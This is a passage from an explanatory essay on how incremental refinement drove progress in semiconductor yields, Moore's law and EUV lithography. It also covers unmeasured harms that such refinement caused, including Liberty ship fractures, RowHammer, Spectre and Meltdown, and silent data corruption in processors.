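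When an industry borrows technology, its own records understate how much selection went into its progress. A solar manufacturer that buys a wire saw may have compared only three or four models, but the saw's makers and their earlier customers had already tested and discarded many designs. The solar industry's records include none of that selection. The same is true of the melt shop's transformers.

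It also limits how far one industry's curve can serve as a model for another. Solar manufacturers could take a steady supply of tested improvements from the chip industry, which was far larger and was spending heavily on its own progress. Manufacturers of a technology without such a related industry would have to find and pay for more of their improvements themselves.

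## Yield learning in chip factories

Chip makers have cut their costs in large part by making fewer faulty chips. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, report that as much as 90% of a new memory chip's output may fail at first, and that the failure rate can drop below 10% with experience. A wafer, the silicon disc on which a factory makes many chips at once, costs about the same to process however many of its chips work, so the factory can end up with nine times as many good chips for about the same processing cost.

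### Hundreds of steps in a row

A factory builds the circuits on a wafer in layers. For a typical layer, machines deposit a thin film of insulating or conducting material and coat it with a light-sensitive chemical. Photolithography projects the layer's pattern onto the coating, and etching then removes the film wherever the pattern has left it exposed. Other steps heat the wafer, polish it flat for the next layer, or implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The sequence then repeats with a new pattern, which has to line up with those beneath it. At the end, the factory tests every chip electrically, cuts up the wafer and packages the chips that passed.

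*Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) reports that making chips with features smaller than a micron, about a hundredth of the width of a hair, took more than a hundred main steps and hundreds of individual operations. Many of these operations relied more on know-how than on science, and a single speck of dust could ruin a chip.

Small failure rates matter because a chip has to survive every step. If a process has 1,000 steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time, 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, of chips survive. If each succeeds 99.99% of the time, 90% survive. An improvement of less than a tenth of a percentage point at each step therefore multiplies the output of working chips by about 2.5.

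### The arithmetic of defects

Engineers usually count fatal defects per square centimeter of wafer, a figure they call the defect density. A chip of area A on a wafer with defect density D has A × D defects on average. If the defects fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is

yield = e^(−A × D)

If defects fall at random, the yield of a 1 cm² chip is 61% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 90% at 0.1. That improvement cuts the cost of a working chip by a third. For a 4 cm² chip, it raises the yield from 14% to 67%, which gives the factory almost five times as many working chips. Real defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same chip and fewer chips are spoiled than these figures imply.

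Defects from different machines add up. Suppose the 0.5 defects per cm² come from 100 equal sources. Eliminating one source raises the yield of the 1 cm² chip from 60.7% to 61.0%, an increase in output of only 0.5%. Eliminating 80 raises the yield to 90%, which increases output by half. Perfect yield would then add only another 11%, so larger savings have to come from elsewhere, mainly from new chip generations that fit more onto each wafer.

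A factory can also report a higher yield without fixing anything. Appleyard and colleagues distinguish line yield, the share of wafers that get through the whole process, from die yield, the share of chips on those wafers that pass the final tests. A factory that scraps doubtful wafers early will report a higher die yield and a lower line yield. This can be sensible, because it avoids putting bad wafers through hundreds more operations, but anyone who looked only at die yield would overstate the factory's progress.

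### Finding the cause of a fault

Defects come from stray particles or from process steps that drift out of tolerance, such as an etch that goes too deep. Appleyard and colleagues describe the second kind as the more serious problem in new processes, whose settings engineers do not yet understand well. In an industry roadmap, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018) divides yield work into modeling yield and setting a defect budget, detecting defects, learning from them, and controlling contamination.

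Engineers often test a change by splitting a lot, which is a batch of wafers that normally travel through the factory together. Half the wafers get the existing recipe at one step and half get the new one. All of them go through the same remaining steps, so the change probably caused any difference in yield.

Small improvements are hard to detect from final yield, however. If each wafer holds 600 chips, engineers testing the fix that raises yield from 60.7% to 61.0% would need nearly 800 wafers with the fix and as many without it for the gain to be three times the typical chance variation. They would need more if the wafers also differ for other reasons.

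Measuring the step by itself is much easier. If each defect in the example is one particle, the faulty machine drops three or four on every 300-millimeter wafer. Engineers can run 20 blank wafers through it, count about 70 particles, repair it, and count again. The count gives them feedback on a single step, like the safe whose dials click at their correct settings. It is a proxy, since a particle may land where it does no harm, but the factory can check it against final yield over the following months.

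Once a process step works, engineers use statistical process control to keep it stable. They measure a sample of wafers after the step and investigate when a reading is more than about three standard deviations from its usual value. Even when a step is working normally, about one reading in 370 falls outside these limits by chance, so a factory that takes one reading at each of 1,000 steps should expect two or three false alarms. Tighter limits would catch faults sooner, but engineers would spend more time investigating false alarms.

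Testing steps separately has limits, because steps affect one another. Appleyard and colleagues found that even groups of steps already proven in production often gave unexpected results when a factory combined them with new ones. *Reliability Analysis of Semiconductor Material Processing for Advanced Integrated Circuit Chip Manufacturing* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) describes how small local fluctuations in one step can carry through later ones and cause defects or early failures. David Mowery, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) that chip process development still relied heavily on trial and error and remarkably little on simulation.

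### Copying a process exactly

Intel used a policy called Copy Exactly to run a working process in more than one factory. In a talk published as STVP's *Copy Exactly* (2024), an Intel executive recalled announcing the policy at a meeting of 21 people. When someone asked whether they would get to vote, the executive said yes, "but I have 22 votes." Every factory was to have the same equipment, recipes, air conditioning and even paint. Mowery pointed out that Intel copied the length of the pipes because nobody understood the process well enough to know which details mattered.

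Intel's Copy EXACTLY! policy annoyed engineers who wanted to adjust their own machines, but the company had a reason to stop them. *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output* (Gasser, 1998) reviewed Intel's earlier one-micron process and concluded that uncontrolled engineering innovation can limit output while a factory takes over a new process. According to McDonald's *The Evolution of Intel's Copy EXACTLY! Technology Transfer Method*, unexpected results had once been easy to trace because relatively few things changed in a transfer. At one micron this became harder, and engineers had to check each step against a target value or a set of limits.

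This is some evidence against the idea that competent local improvements simply add up. Intel's engineers presumably had good reasons for each adjustment, yet the company got more chips when it forbade them to make adjustments independently. Gasser and McDonald both worked for Intel and were describing its policy, so their accounts are not neutral. But a statistical study of many companies' factories also found that a new process performed better when the developing and receiving factories had identical equipment.

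### How fast chipmakers learn

Chipmakers rarely publish their costs, so economists infer them. They take observed prices and output, assume a model of how the firms compete, and work back to the costs that would make the firms behave as they did. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on the model.

Irwin and Klenow used quarterly shipments by 32 firms for seven generations of memory chips between 1974 and 1992. They found an average learning rate of 20%, ranging from 10% to 27%. The usual figure until then had been 28%, which came from a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study that simply compared average prices with total output. Each additional chip a firm made added about three times as much to its experience as a competitor's chip did. Since competitors together typically made more than three times as much as any one firm, most of a firm's effective experience still came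 from them.

Little of this learning carried over to the next generation of memory chip. Irwin and Klenow found weak evidence of carryover in two of the seven generations and none in the rest.

Contract manufacturers, which make chips that other companies design, show a similar rate only if researchers count what they learn from one another. In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024, revised February 2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues analyzed 17,089 survey responses about wafer prices from 2004 to 2019. Taiwan and Japan, the first to offer a new technology, started with high prices that fell fast. China entered later with a lower price that fell slowly. China would seem to have learned almost nothing if only its own production counted as experience, but if experience elsewhere counts too, its low starting price reflects what others had already learned.

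Goldberg and colleagues could not rule out that China subsidized its early production, but later entrants in other countries also started with lower prices. They think buyers and equipment suppliers may carry knowledge from one manufacturer to another. Their figures measure the price per wafer, not per working chip, so they leave out some of the benefit buyers get from better yields.

Most memory firms also sell two or three generations of chip at once. Extra output of one lowers the price of the others, which gives the firm a reason to hold back. Economists who ignore this will misinterpret the firm's output decisions and therefore misestimate its costs. Siebert (2002), in *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects over the Life Cycle*, estimated a learning rate of 51% for one memory chip when treating each generation as a separate business, but 28% when allowing for competition between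 generations. This suggested that single-product estimates are too high. Siebert (2010), in *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms*, reworked the model and found the opposite. Including the firm's other chips gave a learning rate of about 20%, around 10% higher than leaving them out. Accounting for other generations therefore changes the estimate, but the two papers disagree on whether it raises or lowers it.

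| Study | What the model allows for | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Irwin and Klenow, memory chips | Learning from own and competitors' output | 20% on average |
| Siebert (2002), one memory chip | Each generation as a separate business | 51% |
| The same | Competition between a firm's own generations | 28% |
| Siebert (2010), memory chips | Competition between a firm's own generations | about 20% |
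| Goldberg and colleagues, contract makers | Learning only from own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| The same | Learning from own output of all technologies | 12.4% |
| The same | Learning from other countries' output as well | 22.3% |

### Learning as deliberate work

A learning rate of 20% per doubling does not explain why factories improve. In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Hatch and Mowery (1998) tracked defect densities inside factories, which gave them better data than prices. They concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate efforts to raise yields and was not a by-product of volume. In an earlier version of the analysis, which Appleyard and colleagues summarize, defects fell faster when managers assigned more engineers to experiments and organized problem-solving.

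Engineers' time therefore limited learning. Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process drew engineers away from a factory's older processes, which then improved more slowly. If a shortage of engineers' attention holds yields back, AI systems that could do some of the same diagnostic work might speed up learning without any brilliant ideas.

Some of the learning was also lost when a process moved from the development factory to the production factory, because part of what engineers had worked out applied only to the original building and its machines. The loss was smaller if the company had a dedicated development factory, put it near the production factory and gave both the same equipment.

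Firms that started with low yields were slow to catch up. Among eight processes for making four-megabit memory chips, Appleyard and colleagues estimated that low yields added almost $14 to the cost of each chip for one early entrant. With perfect yield, the average chip would have cost $15. The gaps between producers narrowed but had not closed after three years. But firms lost more money by being late to market than by having poor yields, because prices fell so quickly. A company could therefore have good reason to start production with a process it knew was immature.

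Factories with much the same machines performed very differently, so most of the work of improving yield evidently remained after the equipment was bought. Robert Leachman and David Hodges, engineers at Berkeley who compared factories around the world in the 1990s, found that defect density and other measures of performance varied by factors of three to five. In the example of the 1 cm² chip, a fivefold increase in defect density lowers yield from 90% to 61%.

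A typical change, such as a cleaner pump or a slightly shorter etch, may alter a chip's cost by less than 1%, but it still has to meet strict requirements. It must beat the current recipe in a controlled experiment and stay within limits at every later step, and at a company like Intel it cannot stay in one factory. Engineers who test this carefully will keep few changes that have no benefit. However, the tests can only catch problems that they measure, and a chip that passes on the day it leaves the factory counts towards yield even if it wears out two years early. Manufacturers run endurance tests to catch such faults before a new product goes on sale, but they cannot wait two years for the results.

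## Moore's law across chip generations and the rising research effort behind it

Once nearly every chip on a wafer works, further progress requires a new chip generation with smaller transistors, the switches that make up digital circuits. Pillai's *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry* cites an estimate that the average cost of making a microprocessor, a computer's main chip, rose by 3.7% between 1993 and 1999. Over the 1990s, the performance of Intel's microprocessors grew by about 50% a year. Buyers therefore gained mainly because each new generation performed far better for about the same money.

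### Smaller transistors at constant heat

Intel went through 14 chip generations between 1971 and 2008, and its transistors shrank from 10 micrometers to 0.045, a factor of 222. In a typical generation, every length shrank to about 0.7 times its previous size. Since 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, about twice as many transistors fit into the same area.

Smaller transistors also ran faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained why in 1974, and engineers call the rule Dennard scaling. The power that a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to

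C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the number of times it switches per second. Suppose engineers multiply all lengths and the voltage by 0.7. Capacitance also falls to 0.7 of its old value, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7 times as often, or about 1.4 times. Its power is then

0.7 × 0.7² × 1/0.7 = 0.49

of what it was. Its area has also fallen to 0.49, so the power per square millimeter stays the same. Each generation gave designers twice as many transistors, each about 40% faster, for the same electricity and heat.

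Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage as transistors shrank, which kept the heat per square millimeter roughly constant. They could not keep lowering it because a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering the voltage at which it turns on by a tenth of a volt makes the leak roughly ten times as large. With the voltage fixed, the power of each transistor no longer falls when it shrinks and speeds up, so doubling the number of transistors in the same area doubles the heat. Even if designers give up the extra speed, the heat per square millimeter rises by about 40% per generation.

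Intel ran into this limit with the Pentium 4. It had planned to extend that design for years, but the chips ran too hot to work properly, so it switched to putting several processor cores on one chip. A program benefits from extra cores only if programmers can divide it into parts that run at the same time. By Pillai's estimates, doubling the number of transistors without making them smaller raised performance by about 72% in the 1990s but by only about 10% between 2001 and 2008. Intel's annual performance growth fell from 50% to 23% although the number of transistors kept rising with each generation as before, so transistor count was no longer the good proxy for speed it had been for three decades.

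Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors by changing their materials and shape. A transistor's gate is an electrode that turns the current on and off through a thin insulating layer. By the early 2000s this layer was only about five atoms thick, and current leaked through it. In 2007 Intel replaced the usual silicon dioxide with a hafnium-based material that works as well in a thicker layer. A few years later Intel turned the current's path into an upright fin, so that the gate could control the current from three sides. Samsung began producing transistors with the gate on all four sides in 2022. These changes were larger steps than adjusting the manufacturing process, because they replaced parts that engineers had refined for decades.

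### Better machines and a common schedule

Chipmakers buy most of their machines from specialized suppliers, and in Pillai's model these purchases drive progress. Suppliers improve their machines at irregular intervals, and each improvement allows transistors to shrink by a fixed percentage. Adopting new machines has a large one-time cost. Intel, for example, put the cost of moving to its 32-nanometer generation at $7 billion. A chipmaker therefore profits by skipping some improvements and moving only when the best machines on the market are far enough ahead of its own.

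Pillai estimated that Intel adopted every fourth improvement in its suppliers' machines. If so, each improvement shrank transistors by about 8 or 9%. The estimate is based on only 13 intervals between generations at one company. It suggests that the doublings in Moore's law came partly from chipmakers combining several smaller improvements into each generation.

The interval between Intel's chip generations shortened from 4.35 years before 1990 to 2.1 years in the 1990s. Pillai attributes the faster performance growth of that decade mainly to suppliers, whose rate of innovation roughly doubled. After 2000 the suppliers kept up their pace, and the slowdown in performance growth came entirely from Intel's difficulty in turning extra transistors into speed.

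Suppliers may have sped up partly because the industry began to coordinate its research. In the late 1980s, American chipmakers that were losing sales to Japanese rivals formed SEMATECH, a research consortium subsidized by the government. It began publishing roadmaps that described what chip generations up to 15 years ahead would require, which technical barriers stood in the way, and how firms might overcome them. The roadmaps later became international.

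A roadmap helps because no firm can introduce a chip generation alone. A lithography machine is useless without a mask that carries the circuit pattern and a photoresist, a coating that reacts to the machine's light. Different companies make these, and each has to start work years before it can sell anything. They learned from the roadmap what the others expected to have ready and when.

It is unclear whether the roadmap caused the acceleration. Editions from the 1990s forecast a new generation every three years, but the industry delivered one about every two, so the roadmap was not simply a self-fulfilling prophecy. Firms may have used it to learn their competitors' targets and then tried to reach them sooner.

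### Four decades of extreme ultraviolet lithography

The smallest detail that a lithography machine can print in one exposure is roughly

k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The factor k covers everything else, including the mask and the photoresist, and cannot go below 0.25. For finer details, engineers need a shorter wavelength, a wider lens or a smaller k.

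By the 1980s, engineers knew that the deep ultraviolet light then entering use would eventually be too coarse. One proposed replacement was extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The EUV light now used in chip factories has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, compared with 193 for the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines. Air and glass absorb it, so the machine must work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To produce the light, a laser vaporizes 50,000 droplets of tin per second.

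VerWey (2024) dates research on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography to 1981 in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography*. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, a researcher at the Japanese company NTT, presented the first images printed with EUV to an audience that hardly believed them. The same year, reviewers for the US government rejected a proposal from AT&T Bell Laboratories because they thought silicon chips would never need such fine details. In 1997 a SEMATECH task force ranked EUV last of four candidates to replace deep ultraviolet light.

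The rivals failed for practical reasons. IBM and NTT gave up on X-ray lithography because they could not solve the problems with its masks, and Nikon abandoned electron beams in 2005 because they were too slow for mass production. A committee of competent experts choosing from a short list would have discarded the eventual winner. The industry avoided this because separate companies and governments kept paying for different options until factory requirements determined the choice.

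The US Department of Energy stopped funding its EUV program in the 1990s, and a consortium led by Intel then committed $250 million to keep researchers at the national laboratories working. The Dutch company ASML joined the consortium in 1999. By 2011 its last competitor, Nikon, had dropped out because of the cost. ASML was short of cash too, and in 2012 its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC together committed about $6 billion in exchange for shares. The price of an EUV machine rose from the $15–20 million that suppliers quoted in 2001 to $120 million in 2010. According to ASML, its research spending on all products was €7.0 billion over the five years to 2019.

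*Making EUV* (Hofman 2022), ASML's own account, quotes the engineer Jos Benschop admitting that volume production with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light began 13 years later than he had predicted. ASML delivered a machine to Samsung in 2010, but its light was too weak to print wafers at an affordable rate. The company needed a 250-watt light source, enough for about 125 wafers an hour, and achieved it only after many setbacks. Chipmakers then spent one or two generations learning to use the machines. They had to adjust masks, photoresists and design software together because a change in one affected the others. The first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

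EUV was a nearly four-decade bet on a completely new kind of machine, rather than a small step picked from a few alternatives. *Lithography tool and competitive transition history*, from Chip History, describes an earlier change, from projection machines to steppers, as arguably more tumultuous. But most of the work within the EUV program was ordinary engineering. A machine contains about 100,000 parts from some 5,000 suppliers, and people had to make each part reliable.

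### Why the trend stayed smooth

In its mid-1990s roadmap, the industry forecast that it would need a new kind of lithography by 2005 to keep up with Moore's law. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography arrived 14 years after that date, and the trend continued in the meantime because engineers found more ways to use deep ultraviolet light.

*A partnership built on the dream of EUV success* (2023), by TNO, a Dutch research institute that worked with ASML, describes immersion lithography, one of the improvements that let chipmakers print finer details. Engineers put a liquid between the lens and the wafer, which raised the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35 and made the finest details about 30% smaller. Better masks and photoresists reduced k, the process-dependent factor in the formula for the smallest printable detail. When a single exposure still couldn't print fine enough details,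 chipmakers split the pattern into several coarser ones and printed them in turn, each slightly offset from the last.

Each extra lithography step slowed production, added cost and created another chance of defects. ASML estimates that a 7-nanometer chip takes 34 steps with deep ultraviolet light and nine with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Works in Progress' *The world's most complex machine* suggests that a 5-nanometer chip might have needed as many as a hundred steps without EUV.

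By the time EUV arrived, years of refinement had pushed the older method much further than anyone had planned. Chipmakers adopted EUV at about the point where it became cheaper than adding another round of steps to the older method. The two methods cost roughly the same by then, so even a revolutionary machine caused no visible jump.

### Density, cost and performance in the mid-2020s

Transistor density now grows much more slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometer generation in late 2025. By its own figures, this generation fits about 15% more transistors into the same area of a typical chip than the one before. A full generation used to bring 100%. Generation names stopped describing the size of any part long ago. VerWey wrote in 2024 that the end of Moore's law was in sight and that even EUV could not prevent it.

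Milind Shah of Google calculated in 2023 that cost per transistor had hardly fallen since the 28-nanometer generation of the early 2010s. By that measure, which Moore himself used in 1965, the law has been faltering for over a decade.

Performance per dollar has continued to improve. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it was rising by about 30% a year for chips that run AI systems. In the 1990s, quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by 47% a year, so a dollar bought nearly twice as much each year. The two figures are only roughly comparable because they cover different kinds of chips.

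Much of the recent gain comes from design and packaging. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. Its successor, the B200, has 208 billion on two pieces joined in one package. TSMC makes both with versions of the same generation of its manufacturing process. Using a second piece accounts for a factor of 2 in the 2.6-fold increase, and fitting more transistors onto each piece accounts for about 1.3. The B200 does a little over twice as many calculations per second, partly because it draws more power. A second piece of silicon costs about as much as the first, so joining them doesn't make transistors cheaper.

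### Eighteen times the research effort

Chip density kept doubling on schedule, but each doubling took more work than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimated that keeping up Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers from around the world and divided it by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is the number of researchers that the money could have hired, although some of it bought laboratory equipment. This number rose by a factor of 18 between 1971 and 2014. They assumed that the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady 35% a year, or doubled every two years. Research productivity, or growth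 per researcher, therefore fell by the same factor of 18, or about half every ten years.

The size of the increase depends on which spending counts:

| Research spending included | Increase, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| Each firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| All spending by specialized chip firms, with less weight on conglomerates and some newer firms | 26-fold |
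| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The figure for Intel is extreme because the company was tiny in 1971, when it accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending.

Bloom and colleagues also estimated how quickly returns to research effort shrink as the technology advances. They divided the yearly fall in research productivity (7%) by the yearly growth in transistors (35%) and got 0.2, so each doubling requires about 15% more effort than the one before (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15). For the American economy as a whole, the same ratio is 3.4, so doubling productivity again would take more than ten times the effort. Research productivity fell quickly in semiconductors because the industry went through more than 21 doublings, although each one made the next only a little harder.

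### Objections to the estimate

Researchers may duplicate one another's work, so doubling their number may produce less than twice as many ideas. When Bloom and colleagues allowed for this, research productivity still fell, by 5.1% a year rather than 6.8%. Their count of research effort also leaves out government and university research, which included much of the early work on EUV. If the public share shrank over time, total effort rose by less than they estimated.

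A critic on the blog Nintil asked whether ideas had become harder to find or Intel had become worse at finding them. Intel's research spending rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015, while its rival AMD's rose only 2.4-fold, yet AMD's processors later improved much faster. But AMD no longer makes its own chips and may have learned from Intel. The critic therefore counted only TSMC and the equipment makers, which concentrate on manufacturing, and found that their research effort rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015.

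The critic concluded that the original result stands. The new figure matches the lowest estimate by Bloom and colleagues, but it covers 20 years instead of 43, so it implies a faster rise. TSMC was also growing from a small company into the industry's main manufacturer, and some of its research presumably replaced work that its customers used to do themselves.

In another objection, Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense, so the latest doubling added as much density as all the earlier ones together. It is hardly surprising that this took more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection changes what the result means for the theory of economic growth, but not how many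 researchers the industry needed.

Their estimate can be used for a rough calculation of progress with research effort fixed at its 1971 level. The first doubling of transistor count would have taken about two years, and each later one about 15% longer than the one before. The tenth would have taken more than seven years and ended around 2014. Chips would then have had about 1,000 times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of about 3 million times.

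Moore's law therefore depended on a growing research effort. A constant number of engineers could still have improved chips a great deal, but they would have fallen further behind its schedule every year. The industry kept to the schedule by spending more and by coordinating that spending across companies. Coordination was necessary because a brighter EUV light source would have been useless without mirrors, masks and photoresists that could work with it.

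## Damage that cost-driven refinement caused before anyone measured it

Chipmakers spent most of their growing research effort on density, speed and cost, which they measured closely. A product can improve on such measures while a property nobody tests gets worse. This happened at least three times with chips and once, more visibly, with Second World War cargo ships.

### Liberty ships

American yards built 2,708 Liberty ships in four years, more than any other kind of ship before or since, according to Invention & Technology's *The Ships That Broke Hitler's Blockade*. Labor hours and building time, both well recorded, fell steeply. Much of the saving came from welding hulls together from large prefabricated sections instead of riveting them plate by plate, the traditional method.

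Those records contained nothing on how the steel behaved in cold water. Mills tested plates for strength, and the plates were strong enough, but the steel became brittle near freezing. A crack could start at a sharp corner, such as the corner of a hatch, and run through the hull. It would usually stop at the edge of the plate in a riveted ship, but it could cross the seam in a welded one.

The first Liberty ship was launched in September 1941, and reports of serious fractures accumulated over the winter of 1942–43. In January 1943 a new welded tanker of another type, the *Schenectady*, cracked almost in two at its dock in Oregon, in calm weather. A government board investigated, and Constance Tipper, a metallurgist at Cambridge, traced the fractures to the steel becoming brittle in the cold, not to welding itself. Shipyards rounded the hatch corners and riveted on straps to stop cracks. Later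 standards required ship steel to be tested for toughness as well as strength.

Thompson, whose capital data had already lowered estimates of how much of the yards' progress came from learning, also found that fractures were more common in ships built faster. Some of the labor hours the yards saved may therefore have come from less careful work. Haste can't fully explain the fractures, because slow yards used the same brittle steel and square hatches. The switch to welding was also a large change, so only the later increase in speed counts as incremental improvement.

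### Memory cells that disturb their neighbors

A computer's main memory, called DRAM, stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell. The cells lie in rows, and because charge leaks away, the computer restores every row at least once every 64 milliseconds. Memory makers have spent decades packing cells more tightly to lower the cost per bit.

Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, gave three reasons why shrinking memory cells makes memory less reliable. A smaller cell holds less charge, so its bit is easier to corrupt. Cells that sit closer together affect one another electrically. Manufacturing also varies more at small sizes, which leaves more cells that are unusually easy to disturb. The team found that opening one row many times in quick succession makes cells in nearby rows leak charge faster, sometimes so fast that they lose their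 data before the next refresh. This effect is now called RowHammer.

*RowHammer* (2016) summarizes a study that found RowHammer errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested, or 85%, including every module from 2012 and 2013. The oldest affected module dated from 2010.

Memory makers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells could disturb one another. They improved the insulation between cells and screened finished chips for the problem, but faulty chips still got through. Each new design met its specification for capacity and speed, but data sheets did not list how many times a row could be opened before its neighbors lost data. Intel was filing patent applications on the problem by 2012, about two years after the oldest affected module was made, but the public learned of it only in 2014. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, recalls that one conference rejected the paper describing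 it in 2013, and that two of the six reviewers at the next wanted to reject it.

The flaw is also a security risk, because it lets a program alter another program's data without accessing it. Computer makers responded by refreshing memory more often, which slows computers and uses more energy. Memory makers built protection into their next generation, DDR4, and declared it free of the problem, but researchers showed in 2020 that it was still vulnerable.

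In 2014, the weakest memory cells failed after a neighboring row had been opened about 139,000 times. By 2020, about 10,000 openings were enough, a drop of more than 90%, while memory kept improving by its ordinary measures.

The problem remains unsolved in late 2026. According to *ARTA* (2026), the April 2024 update of the standard for DDR5, the generation after DDR4, added a counter to each row so that a chip can detect when the row's neighbors are at risk. A counter helps only if the designer knows how high the count can safely go. Bostancı, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *HARE*, tested 180 DDR4 chips from four manufacturers and found that the limit for the same row changes unpredictably from one measurement to the next. In one module, the lowest value in 2,000 rounds of measurement did not appear until the 1,539th. They also simulated systems whose protection relied on a single round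 of measurement, and 99.9% of these had an error that the chip could not correct. Setting the assumed limit at half the measured value made such errors very unlikely, but the protection then triggers more often, which slows the memory.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Безопасность за чужой счёт* ("Security at someone else's expense") that AMD slowed DDR5 memory to guard against an attack that nobody had yet seen in practice. Nvidia had recommended error correction, which uses extra bits to repair damaged ones, for graphics processors, but Amir (2026) describes new research in *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* in which it was not enough. Mutlu (2026) notes in *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* that the accepted mechanisms for read disturbance do not fully explain the results of experiments on real chips, and proposes revised ones.

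### Processors that leaked data

From the mid-1990s, mainstream processors became faster partly by predicting what a program would do next and working ahead, because fetching data from main memory is slow. If a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results. It also keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast store on the chip. Designers refined both techniques for two decades, checking that programs ran faster and still gave correct results.

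In January 2018 several groups of researchers, including Google's Project Zero security team, disclosed two families of processor flaws, Spectre and Meltdown. After a processor discards its wrong guesses, traces of them remain in the cache, and under some conditions a program could use those traces to infer data it had no permission to read. Tests of whether programs gave the right answers could not detect the discarded work. Processors with these flaws had been on sale for more than twenty years.

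Makers of operating systems and processors issued updates, some of which noticeably slowed certain kinds of work, and later chips included hardware changes. Researchers kept finding variants for years. Neither technique leaks data in this way by itself. The harm came from combining them, and the guarantee that a series of mild choices is safe weakens fastest for harms of this kind.

### Processors that compute wrongly without warning

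A processor with a manufacturing defect can also give a wrong answer and keep running with no sign of an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. DSHR's Blog's *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) includes long extracts from the first detailed accounts, by Facebook and Google.

At Facebook, now Meta, files went missing from a database. Engineers eventually traced the loss to a single core, one of the calculating units on a processor. The program computed file sizes and skipped any file with a size of zero. When calculating 1.1 to the 53rd power, rounded down, that core always returned 0 instead of 156, though it calculated the 52nd power correctly. The machine's logs showed no fault. At Google, a data-analysis system began to produce wrong results after a correct and harmless-looking software change made servers use some rarely needed instructions more heavily. Those instructions did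 not work on a few machines.

Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) report in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that Google's engineers first noticed the problem in 2016 or 2017. They estimate that about 5,000 of every million processors in Google's data centers have a defect that factory tests missed, against an industry target of 100 to 500. About 1,000 in a million give wrong results without signaling an error. Meta found a similar rate of one device in a thousand, according to VentureBeat's *How Meta detects and mitigates silent errors*. The risk is small for someone with one computer, but a calculation spread over 10,000 processors will on average include ten that give wrong results.

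Factory economics help explain why such chips get through. Mitra and colleagues report that chipmakers often regard more than a few minutes of testing per chip as impractical. A typical bad processor in their own tests gave about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 1,200 hours. If the errors came at an even rate, running the same tests for five minutes would expose such a chip about once in 15,000 attempts. Factory tests target known kinds of defect and do much better than that, but a few minutes of ordinary work would rarely expose the chip.

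It is less certain that refinement caused this problem than it is for memory. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju 2021) attributes it to smaller features and more elaborate designs, but also lists other possible reasons Google's engineers noticed it only recently, such as larger fleets of servers and fewer software bugs to mask it. In Mitra and colleagues' paper, the rate of silently faulty chips does not rise steadily as transistors shrink. It ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven kinds of processor, and is relatively low in both the oldest and newest generations. The comparison is rough, because older machines have been in service longer and engineers have become better at finding faults. It is better evidence that more factory testing has not solved the problem than that each generation made it worse.

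Companies now look for faulty chips in machines already in service. Meta (2022) described two kinds of test, one during normal operation and one while machines are already idle for other reasons. Mitra and colleagues describe a fleet in which testing before deployment caught only 12% of the defective machines. Later tests caught 29%, investigations of suspicious events 49%, and checks inside important software the remaining 10%. Google's Spanner database detects or prevents corruption from faulty hardware several times a week, according to Bacon.

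These checks limit the damage but don't remove its source. *SDCs in the Wild*, a study by engineers at ByteDance, found that standard industry tests missed more than 60% of defective graphics processors, and that faults often appeared only as chips aged. *Revisiting CPU Silent Data Corruptions in Modern Datacenters*, by Wang and Zhang, also calls the existing strategies inefficient. When Google returned a selection of faulty chips, their makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases, and in 18% they found a new test that would catch similar defects.

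### How small steps use up a margin

Engineers usually build parts to bear more than the load they expect. This safety margin is an obvious place to find savings, since a part that can bear three times its intended load still works with a little less metal or charge.

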